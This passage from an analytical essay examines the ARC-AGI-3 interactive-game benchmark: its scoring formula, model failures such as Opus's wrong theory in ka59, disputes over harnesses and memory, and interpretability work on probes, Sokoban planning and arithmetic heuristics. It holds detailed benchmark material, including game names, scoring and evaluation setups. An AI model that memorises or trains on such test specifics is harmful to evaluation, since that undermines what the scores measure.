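Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels add new mechanics and combine them with earlier ones. An agent that learned how an object works on the first level can use that knowledge on the third, while an agent that found a series of moves that happened to work has to start again. The later levels therefore test transfer, and they can distinguish a correct theory of the game from a wrong one that was good enough for the tutorial.

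To limit how much a player's general knowledge helps, *ARC-AGI-3* restricts its games to what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, that shapes can be symmetrical and that some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of real things, and they don't use conventions such as green for "go".

### Keeping the games new and luck out

Every game is supposed to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. To check that two games differ, the designers compare the programs needed to play them. Suppose two games each take a 200-line program to play. If a single program of 200 lines or fewer can play both, it is at least 50% shorter than the two combined, and the games probably have too much in common. This test doesn't measure whether a game resembles something in a model's training data, which is harder to check.

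The designers also ran random agents on the games for up to a million steps and required that none complete any level after the tutorial. They then mapped the states a player can reach on a level and estimated the probability that random moves would win. They allowed at most one win in 10,000 tries. Tutorials can be easier, and random play wins the first level of one game, ls20, once in 355 tries. AutumnBench had no such limit, which is how a random agent was able to beat five language models at planning there.

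Agents may still make progress through smarter search in games that random play can't solve. The winning agent in a 2025 preview competition used a small network to predict which actions would change the picture, and tried those. It scored 12.58% on hidden games without working out what the games were about.

The finished benchmark has 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. Another 55 are semi-private, for testing commercial models over the internet, and 55 are fully private, for the annual competition. The private games are harder and use different mechanics, because the Foundation believes ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles were too much like its public ones. The Foundation also released a program that gets 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves, to show how little a score on them can mean.

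### Scoring by the number of actions

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each level, let $h$ be the number of actions in the human baseline and $a$ the number the agent used. If the agent completes the level, it scores

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

and if it doesn't, it scores 0. Because of the square, an agent that uses twice as many actions as the baseline gets only 25% of the credit, and one that uses ten times as many would get 1%. In the official tests a model has to stop at five times the baseline, so any level it completes is worth at least 4%. Thinking is free, since only actions in the game count.

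Later levels carry more weight. In a game with $n$ levels of which the agent completes the first $k$, the game score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

Suppose that an agent completes three levels of a six-level game and then gets stuck:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
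|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 1.15 | 1 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 4–6 | – | Not completed | 0 | 15 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 4.65 and the weights to 21, so the agent gets 22.1%. The first term in the formula would have limited its score to $6/21$, or 28.6%, however fast it was. This limit also stops an agent from getting more than 100% on a game.

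The details of the metric have varied. The formula in the Foundation's April paper puts the 1.15 inside the square, which would allow a score of 132% on a level, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%, as does *VISTA* (2026) in October. The baseline in April was roughly the median person among those who completed the level. At launch it seems to have been the second-fastest person, a stricter standard, so the earliest scores may not be on quite the same scale as later ones.

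A score of 100% doesn't represent a typical person. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished it. People who gave up on a level don't count towards its baseline. OpenAI estimated from the Foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48%.

### A level won on a wrong theory

At launch, models could hardly play at all, and the best score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Scores this low show almost nothing about what the models understood, so the organisers, ARC Prize, examined 160 runs by the next two models, GPT-5.5 (0.43%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.18%), in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

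The most informative case is the public game ka59. It has two characters and two target outlines, and the player can switch between the characters. Opus identified this layout correctly but inferred that a click teleported the active character. If a click actually switches control to the other character, the active character would seem to teleport. Opus completed the first level in 37 actions using this theory.

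The second level required the game's actual mechanic, which involves matching shapes and pushing. Opus didn't reconsider what a click does. It became fixed on the theory "click each target to fill it" and never recovered from that mistake. It scored 2.04% on the whole game.

Opus won the first level with purposeful moves, not random ones, but its theory of the game was wrong. The error did not affect the outcome until the second level, so anyone who saw only the first would have concluded that Opus understood the game. Similarly, the rule "go to the yellow object, then right" worked while the key and the door were in the same row. The scoring handles this problem fairly well, because the first level is worth less than 5% of a game with six or more levels.

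The wrong theory itself is only weak evidence that Opus failed to learn, since it fitted what had happened so far. Opus's behavior on the second level is better evidence, because the theory had stopped working by then and Opus elaborated it instead of testing it.

In another game, ar25, the player moves pieces and mirror lines so that the reflected shapes match a target. Opus identified the mirrored movement by its fourth step and completed the first level. On the second level it discovered, at step 227, that the mirror line could move, but it then inferred nonexistent rules about punching holes and flipping things, and scored 0.15%. Judging by the score alone would have led to the opposite error, concluding that Opus had missed the relevant concept when it had found it.

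ARC Prize groups the failures into three kinds. In the most common kind, a model identified an action's effect but didn't work out how to use it. In cd82, for example, Opus had identified by step 4 that one key rotated a container and by step 6 that another poured or dipped paint, but it never combined the two into a method for painting the target pattern. In affordance terms, it had learned the effects of single actions but not what the container allowed it to do. In the second kind, models misidentified games as ones from their training data. GPT-5.5, for instance, treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as the arcade game Breakout. In the third kind, which includes ka59, winning a level didn't lead to further success.

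The two models also failed in different ways. Opus tended to settle on a theory early and act on it even when it was false. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, often including the right one, but didn't commit to any of them. In ka59, it correctly identified the outlines and the second character but never used them to form a plan.

ARC Prize used AI models for much of this analysis. Its staff prepared a correct strategy for each game, the coding agents Codex and Claude Code compared the players' reasoning with it, and a person then checked the findings by hand. ARC Prize doesn't report how often that person disagreed or how many runs fell under each heading. The individual cases are more convincing than the general picture, because anyone can watch the replays and see, for instance, that Opus kept clicking on targets. The evidence about GPT-5.5 is weaker because its reasoning wasn't visible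 in the official runs, so the analysis uses separate runs with a setup that encouraged it to describe its thinking.

### From under 1% to 100%

Scores rose quickly after that. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best verified score on the semi-private games, 7.8%, and later that month Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because the result depended so much on the harness. The standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that a company built for its own models, which carry the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarise the conversation when it gets too long.

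| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from Faisal. GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, had done so by 18 November, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

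Unlike the models tested at launch, those from July onwards were trained when their developers could have known what ARC-AGI-3 looked like. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have had Opus 5 practise on similar puzzles, though there is no evidence that it used the actual games, and Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement.

Some evidence for this comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as two rival models, and improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making its first move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result on an unusual game might be a fluke, and that Opus 4.8 had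 beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games too.

Kamradt is right that a single game proves little, but the puzzle that Opus 5 solved in advance points to a more general weakness in the scoring. An agent that states the rules before it acts must have recognised them, because it has had no chance to learn how its actions work. Counting actions can't distinguish an agent that explores efficiently from one that has seen something similar and doesn't need to explore. If anything, it favours the second agent, because recognising the rules takes no actions.

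*Continual-ARC* (2026), however, provides some evidence that agents don't depend on familiarity with the public games. It used agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 to write 28 new games on ARC Prize's engine, each designed to be unlike the 25 public ones. Opus 5.5 then solved all 112 of the new levels it played. GLM-5.3 Flash, which had no part in writing or choosing the games, solved 43% of the levels in the chosen games and 40% of the levels in the public games. If GLM had depended on familiarity with the public games, it should have done worse on the new ones.

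This makes it unlikely that GLM had merely memorised the public games, but it doesn't rule out that GLM had practised on the whole genre. Several of the new games are versions of well-known puzzles. Opus 5.5's perfect score is weaker evidence, because the same model wrote the games and may easily guess its own ideas. No person has played the new games, so there is no human baseline.

### Rules in a private shorthand

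GPT-6 Astra's notes are the best evidence that it learned how the games work. In the standard harness, a model can write notes and carry them from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra filled these notes with its own compact, algebra-like shorthand.

In the game s5i5, for example, the player clicks on controls to change the lengths of coloured mechanisms. One of Astra's notes lists which cell to click for each operation, such as rotating the colour-9 mechanism or changing its length. Another gives the current length of each mechanism. A third is a plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which means lengthening the colour-8 mechanism, retracting the colour-10 one and then shortening the colour-8 one again. The order of these steps matters, and Astra worked it out before making the moves.

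These notes separate the rules of the game from its current state and from the plan. An agent would need that separation to handle a new arrangement on the next level, where it can keep the rules and replace the rest, but not to replay a stored series of moves. The notes are also better evidence than the rules that models stated for ConceptARC puzzles, which a model might have written to justify an answer it had already reached. If the harness discards everything but the notes and some recent history, the model's later actions have to depend on them.

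Evaluators could test whether an agent relies on its notes by swapping the coordinates of two controls in them. An agent that relies on them should click the wrong control and, if it checks the results of its actions, notice the error and correct the notes.

Astra's efficiency is consistent with this. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize found that once the best models understand a game's mechanics, they play about as efficiently as people. It had expected an AI to need much more exploration than a person, even on games the AI could solve.

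In a harness named PRO-LONG, Astra could also run code, and it wrote small programs for its own use. In tu93, a maze with guards and patrols, it started with a program for finding routes, then added programs for combat, for predicting the patrols, and for comparing its predictions with what happened. A check like the last one might have prevented Opus's failure in ka59.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist who has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, called the results "pretty impressive" and saw them as a vindication. But he also needs to see more, according to gleem in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. It is unclear how robust the rule-writing is, because the games are unusually well suited to it. They are deterministic and have fixed goals, so a short list of exact rules can describe each game completely. A good test would be to make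 one of Astra's controls fail one time in ten and see whether Astra adds a probability to its notes or invents ever more complicated rules to explain the exceptions.

### What the harness lets a model remember

The dispute about harnesses began before Astra. In July, OpenAI's researchers couldn't understand why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, scored only 7.8% on simple puzzle games. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders attribute much of the low score to the official harness.

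The harness had two problems. First, it discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them, but it had to work out the game again at each move. Second, once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold no more than 42 grids, and a game can last hundreds of moves.

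OpenAI then ran Sol with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's earlier reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text because it no longer had to start its reasoning again before each move. OpenAI argues that this is a fairer test, since it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available and customers use them that way.

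ARC Prize favors a minimal harness because, when people design software around a model specifically to play these games, the score partly measures the designers' ingenuity. A common interface also allows direct comparisons between companies. ARC Prize also believes that a truly general AI should be able to manage with a plain interface and decide for itself what to write down.

The Foundation supports this with an experiment from before the launch, in which researchers built harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, tr87, but stayed at 0% on another, bp35. The Foundation concludes that engineered harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. This seems too strong, because neither game was among the three the researchers had worked with, and the harness did carry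 over to one of them. The tr87 result also implies that the model could read that game's grids well enough, so its score of 0% without the harness must have had another cause.

The two sides later came closer to agreeing. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet distinguishes harnesses made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge about it, from general settings available to every customer. He accepts the general settings as long as testers report them along with the cost, though he says using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue". ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

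OpenAI has the better argument about whether a model should keep its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize points out that its human testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter, which is a good reason to exclude tools from the comparison. But the testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning after each move puts the model at a disadvantage to them.

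The results for Astra show how much this matters, and some of them are puzzling:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because the harness keeps the model's visible replies but not its private reasoning. With no reasoning effort, the model has to do its reasoning in the visible reply, while at low effort it may do some of it privately and lose it.

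The bottom row also suggests that retained reasoning doesn't explain all of the improvement. If "none" means that the model does no private reasoning, it has nothing to retain, yet its score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7% with the adapter. Most of this rise must then come from how the adapter handles the rest of the conversation. Running each setting with only one of the two features switched on would settle this. The adapter's results didn't come from more computation either, since Astra's best run with it cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best run in the standard harness.

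Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. But the title overstates the harness's role, because Astra, the newer model, did far better than Sol in both setups. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. In the kind of harness that gave Astra 99.9%, Sol would have scored about 30%, according to an estimate on OpenAI's launch page quoted by intenex, a commenter on Hacker News.

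The comparison that The Decoder reported in July has a similar flaw. Sol's 38.3% was for the public games, which are easier, so it doesn't show that Sol beat Opus 5, which scored 30.2%. In the official harness, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

In the standard harness, an agent may therefore fail the third level because it never learned what a click does, or because it learned this on the first level and the harness then deleted it. Both failures get the same score. GPT-5.5 kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing, which looked like an inability to settle on a theory, but a model that loses its reasoning after every move would behave in much the same way. Forgetting is a less plausible explanation for Opus's trouble with ka59, where it held on to its theory for too long.

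The standard harness keeps whatever a model writes in its replies, and Fable 5.2 reached 81.2% with it, so the games are playable under these conditions. A failure is therefore still evidence that a model lacks a useful skill. The missing skill may be recognising what it will need later and writing it down, rather than understanding what a click does, and a low score can't show which of the two it is.

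### When the harness stores the rules

Other harnesses do much more than add memory. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system AVO raised Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. Zeng and colleagues compared Schema, their harness for writing and checking rules as programs, with ordinary coding harnesses, in which a model can keep notes and run code. Fable 5 completed 14 of the 25 public games with the ordinary harnesses and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 15, but both completed all 25 with Schema. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the best models can understand unfamiliar environments.

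The comparison is a good one because the ordinary harnesses already provided memory and tools, so Schema mainly adds a routine for stating rules, testing them and planning with them. Nobody supplied the right rules, so the models could evidently find them, but in about ten games they failed to do so without the routine. A success with Schema therefore shows that a model can propose a correct rule and revise it when shown a contradiction, but not that it would have looked for the contradiction by itself, which Opus failed to do in ka59.

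An earlier set of Schema results needs more caution. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports a score of 99% that combines two models. Opus 4.8 played first, Fable 5 replayed every game on which Opus had scored below 80, and the researchers kept the higher score for each game. Replaying only the low-scoring games in this way is bound to give a higher average than a single run would.

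Some harnesses also give away part of what the agent is supposed to discover. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tells the agent in its prompt that later levels usually extend earlier mechanics rather than replace them, and that the game is deterministic, so the same actions always produce the same results. The agent can therefore try an action once and trust the result, and it has been told to transfer what it learned on the first level. First-time players in ARC Prize's testing centre have to find this out themselves. Chollet wants to exclude this kind of knowledge about the benchmark, and providing it makes success weaker evidence that the agent would think of transferring a rule without being told.

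*Memento 3* (2026) reports the most efficient play. Its agent, which keeps a rulebook, completed all 25 public games in 7,518 actions, compared with a human baseline of 17,135. As with Astra, the low count could mean that the agent explores very well or that it already knew roughly what to expect. Its developers could also have improved the harness using the same games they report, so the private games would be a much better test.

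The competition that ended in December comes closer to that, because entrants had to run their systems offline on hidden games and couldn't tune them on those games. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, according to Faisal. Frieder describes an agent that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard, a separate ranking during the competition. The agent tries a few actions at a time to test an idea about the game. It records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files, which persist when the model's context fills up and it has to start a new one.

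No one trained the model's weights on the test games, so whatever the agent learned about a game had to be in its files or its context. The developers set up lists for confirmed and rejected rules, but the agent had to fill them in. Whether the knowledge is in a file or in the weights hardly matters for judging if the system learned how the game works, since a person who takes notes has also learned something. It does matter for claims about the model alone, because the practice of recording rejected ideas came from the developers, and without it a model might try the same wrong idea repeatedly.

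Elaborate harnesses don't always help, though. An earlier agent from Tufa Labs, The Duck, won a prize in June with a small open model that played by writing and running Python code. It dropped its oldest messages when it ran out of space. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-crafted tools made the agent worse, and that the gains came from better models and from giving them the game as an image. The Duck may still have had a form of memory, since a running program can keep values after the messages containing them are dropped.

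Evaluators could easily test how much Frieder's agent depends on its files by deleting them after the third level and checking whether it plays the fourth like a beginner. They could also give the files to a different model that has never played the game. If that model plays well at once, the files contain a usable account of the game. Because the files are in plain text, evaluators could also read the list of confirmed rules after the first level and catch a mistaken entry, such as "a click teleports the character", before the agent plays the second.

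## Looking inside the system for the concept

An agent's notes show only what it put into words. Anything else it has learned is in its network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and activations (the numbers the network computes from each input). Researchers with access to these can look for a concept directly.

### Reading a concept and changing it

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a concept from a network's activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether agent B, from the example with keys and doors, represents a door as locked. They record its activations at many moments, label each moment "locked" or "unlocked", train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. Most probes are linear. For each class $k$ the probe learns a vector $w_k$, and it picks the class with the highest score

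$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot g$$

where $g$ is the list of activations. A probe this simple can't do much of the work itself, so if it succeeds, the network has probably already computed something close to the answer.

In an intervention, researchers change the agent's activations and check whether its behaviour changes in the way the concept implies. While the door is still locked, they could add the probe's vector for "unlocked", so that $g' = g + w_{\text{unlocked}}$. If the agent uses this representation to choose its moves, it should now walk to the door without fetching the key. A related method, activation patching, copies activations from one run into another, such as from a run with an open door into one with a locked door.

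A successful probe doesn't show that the agent uses the concept. In most levels the door stays locked until the agent has the key, so the probe might be detecting that the agent has no key yet. The network may also carry information that has no effect on its choices. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained small language models to play tic-tac-toe and gave them boards that can't occur in a legal game. Probes distinguished these boards from legal ones perfectly at every layer, but the models still proposed ordinary moves.

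This example is less striking than it looks. Nothing had ever led the models to respond to an impossible board in any other way. It's also unclear whether the probes were detecting legality. Of the 14,205 impossible boards, 13,637 (96%) have the wrong number of Xs for the number of Os, so a probe could identify those from the counts alone.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that activation patching lets researchers "make definitive causal claims". Patching can show definitively that a change in the network altered its output. But the change may push the activations into a state that never occurs naturally, and the network may then behave oddly for reasons unrelated to the concept, so interventions need controls.

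### A plan inside a Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used both methods on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent had no built-in component for predicting what its moves would do and learned from reward over 250 million steps. Each of its network's three main layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board.

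The researchers guessed that an agent that plans would keep track of two things for each square:

- whether the agent will step onto the square again, and from which direction the next time
- whether it will push a box off the square, and in which direction the next time

Both concepts have five possible values: the four directions and "never". The right label depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers let it finish each level before labelling the earlier moments. A probe therefore has to predict the agent's future moves from its current activations.

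The probes received only the 32 numbers for the square in question. Their F1 scores combine the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases identified. Averaged over the five values, the probes for the middle layer scored about 0.93 for boxes and 0.86 for the agent's own movements. Control probes given the contents of the square instead scored about 0.25 and 0.23.

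Those controls are easy to beat, since the contents of one square give almost no information about a route. When both kinds of probe took a three-by-three patch of squares as input, the controls improved to 0.52 and 0.46, while the probes on activations reached 0.95 and 0.89. The gap is still large. The probes on activations gained little from the larger patch, which suggests that the agent stores its plan for each square in the activations at that square.

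To test whether the agent follows this plan, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which it could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Left alone, it took the short one. The researchers then added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction where the long route begins. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated everything with random vectors of similar size. These are the success rates in percent:

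| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often. For the agent's path, their success varied widely from one set to another, with a standard deviation of 33 to 38 points. Apparently almost any disturbance along the short path can sometimes turn the agent away from it. Without the random vectors as a control, one might have credited all of the 94.6% to the concept. The result for boxes in the third layer is the most convincing because random vectors rarely worked there.

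Another experiment improved the agent's play. It used 200 levels in which a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor containing another box and target. The agent always pushed the first box straight onto the nearby target, which blocked the corridor, so it solved none of the levels. Adding the vectors for a better plan enabled it to solve levels of this kind. A general disturbance is less likely to explain this result, because the agent had to move the box aside and then finish the whole puzzle.

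The agent could also solve most of these levels by itself if the researchers first made it stand still for a few steps. In a similar set, it needed no extra steps to solve at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors, but three to solve at least half of those with the longest. The probes showed its planned path growing backwards from the far end of the corridor. When the path reached the entrance, the agent changed which push it planned to make first. A search would need more time for a longer corridor, unlike a set of stored reactions.

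### Plans, affordances and causes

Bush and colleagues found plans rather than affordances in the sense of Khetarpal and colleagues. An affordance of a square might be "a box here can be pushed left", which stays true wherever the targets are. The probes detect "I will push a box left from here", which changes when the targets move. If a box can go left or up from a square, both are affordances, but the plan contains at most one of them.

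They aren't causal relations in Sokoban either, such as the fact that pushing a box moves it one square unless something is in the way. The interventions show that the plan causes the agent's moves, which is a fact about the agent.

Still, it's hard to see how the agent could make such plans without some knowledge of both kinds. In the examples the researchers show, when they added a wall across a planned route in the middle of a level, the agent found another route. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it only sometimes changed its plan. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent has an implicit world model that can represent future actions and predict their relevant consequences.

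A more direct test would be to train a probe to detect whether a box on a given square can be pushed left, using only squares where the agent does not plan to push anything. Researchers could then make the agent represent an empty square as blocked and see whether it plans a route around that square. They would also have to change the task, perhaps by rewarding the agent for clearing boxes away from the targets, to find out whether the agent can use the same knowledge for a different goal.

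### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

Good performance can also come from many small rules. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found this in four language models that answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

They first used activation patching to find which parts of the network matter. While a model worked on "226 − 68 =", they replaced one component's activation with the one it had for "21 + 17 =". If the model gave more probability to 38 and less to 158, the component was important. In Llama3-8B, the model they describe in most detail, the important components accounted for 96% of performance when everything else was held at its average activation. Within the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough.

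The researchers then plotted when each of these neurons was active. One was active for subtractions whose result was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others were active for patterns such as an even first number. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% fitted at least one such pattern.

An invented example shows how weak rules can combine into an exact answer. For 226 − 68, the rule "between 150 and 180" leaves 31 candidates. Adding the rule "ends in 8" leaves 158, 168 and 178, and adding "has a remainder of 2 when divided by 3" leaves only 158. In the model, each neuron only raises the scores of some numbers, and the model outputs the number with the highest total.

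To check that the model relies on these rules, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, a larger drop than on other problems. Then, for each problem, they switched off the neurons whose rules applied to it. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In another of the models, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even at early stages of training.

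This is strong evidence that the neurons matter for the problems their rules describe. The 91% figure is less certain, because the researchers drew up the list of rules by eye and counted a neuron as matching a rule if its activity overlapped with the rule by more than 60%. The models also process a number such as 226 as a single symbol, which makes it harder to add digit by digit as people do. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that process digits separately may work differently.

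A large enough set of narrow rules may not differ in practice from a concept, but it does differ from a set of memorised answers. There are 501,501 additions of whole numbers with a result of at most 1,000, far too many for 3,200 neurons to store one each.

A method made up of many partial rules can also be sound. Suppose a system has exact rules for finding the remainder when a sum is divided by 7, by 11 and by 13. No single rule is enough to add, but since $7 \times 11 \times 13 = 1{,}001$, the three remainders together identify any sum from 0 to 1,000.

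The rules in Llama3-8B are worse than this because they don't always apply when they should. The problems the model got wrong had, on average, more relevant neurons than those it got right, but the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support. With better rules, the model might make no mistakes on numbers up to 1,000, and no test within that range could then distinguish it from a system with a general procedure.

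The difference would appear when the task changes. Someone who adds column by column can switch to base 9 just by carrying at nine instead of ten, while a system with separate rules for ranges and last digits would have to change many of them. Likewise, an agent with a separate habit for every colour of key would have to learn each new colour from scratch.

### The same picture from two networks

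Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that two networks can behave identically on every possible input and still have very different internals. Their main example is a network that draws a skull. It takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input.

The original network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a set of random variations. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network, with the same architecture but new random weights, to draw the same skull. They used gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error, and the second network's picture looks the same as the original.

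In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, so both sides of the skull come mostly from the same computation. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output. Changing single weights in the bred network made the skull open its mouth or wink, while in the trained network it produced meaningless distortions. The paper calls the bred network's organisation unified and factored, because the network represents each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. It calls the trained network's organisation fractured and entangled.

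The comparison is only weak evidence that large models are badly organised. The network was trained on one skull, which did not require it to represent symmetry as a general fact, and Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might change this. People on Picbreeder also chose among variations at every step, which probably favoured networks that produce sensible variations.

For language models, the paper relies mostly on inconsistent behaviour and on other researchers' findings. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly all three times, but failed every time with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 doesn't make this mistake, but its answers don't show whether it has acquired one general way of adding or just more separate ways that cover more cases.

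Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether the difference has practical consequences. The simplest case is a network for the absolute value of a number, which they built by hand from

$$|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

They repeatedly trained this network to make the slope shallower and then steep again, using only positive numbers. Its outputs for negative numbers stayed nearly correct, while networks that had learned the same function by gradient descent increasingly got them wrong.

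The bred pictures gave the same result. When Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained only the area around the skull's mouth to open and close, the bred network kept the rest of the face intact, while the other network's face gradually fell apart. At first the target pictures came from changing a weight in the bred network, which gave it an obvious advantage. But the bred network also forgot less when the targets were new pictures of an open mouth and a smaller nose, made in an image-editing program. Some other edited targets worked less well.

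The advantage depended on the change fitting the network's organisation. All the networks forgot a great deal when they learned an X painted on one side of the skull. In the absolute-value task, the hand-built network did worse than the others when it had to learn a saw-tooth pattern. A network organised around one regularity can learn variations of it with little loss of what it already knows, but may lose more when it learns something that breaks the regularity. This suggests that researchers could compare two agents with identical scores, without inspecting their internals, by training both on the same small change and seeing what else they get wrong.

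### Networks that infer a rule

The Sokoban agent and the arithmetic models had practised the same kind of task throughout training. Several 2026 studies examine networks that must work out the rules during a test.

In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small agent to sort shapes into buckets. One of two hidden rules applies in each game. For example, a circle belongs in bucket 0 under one rule and bucket 1 under the other. The agent is told only whether its move was accepted. It typically tries one rule and switches if the move is rejected. Its weights stay fixed during the game, so it must be using the results of its recent moves.

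The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the agent's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature was active when the agent opened a game by putting a circle in bucket 1, a guess that was right about half the time. This looks like a representation of trying out a rule. But the researchers also trained the autoencoder to predict the agent's choices, which made features that match those choices more likely, and they didn't test whether changing the features would change the choices. The agent had practised both rules many times, so it was mostly recognising a rule rather than discovering one.

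In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) did intervene on a model's representations. They gave the language model QwQ-32B block-stacking puzzles in which the actions were renamed, using 15 different sets of names. "Pick up" might become "attack", for example. As the model reasoned, its representations of the same action under different names became more alike, levelling off after about 7,000 tokens. When the researchers inserted representations from late in successful attempts into the early stages of new ones, accuracy rose from 33% to as much as 43%.

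A representation of "pick up" that works under several names is close to an abstract concept, but accuracy still depended heavily on the set of names used, ranging from 5% to 47%. It was lowest when the names suggested another coherent activity, such as planting and harvesting. When the names were random strings, the model recognised the original puzzle, so it had probably seen some version of it in training.

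The concepts inside a model may also differ from those the benchmark's designers intended. Mondorf and colleagues found that models' representations of ConceptARC puzzles cluster mainly by operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, rather than by concepts such as "inside and outside". A model might therefore have a general representation of moving an object but handle "inside" differently from puzzle to puzzle. The clusters alone don't show whether the model uses these representations to solve the puzzles.

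### Models that outsiders can't open

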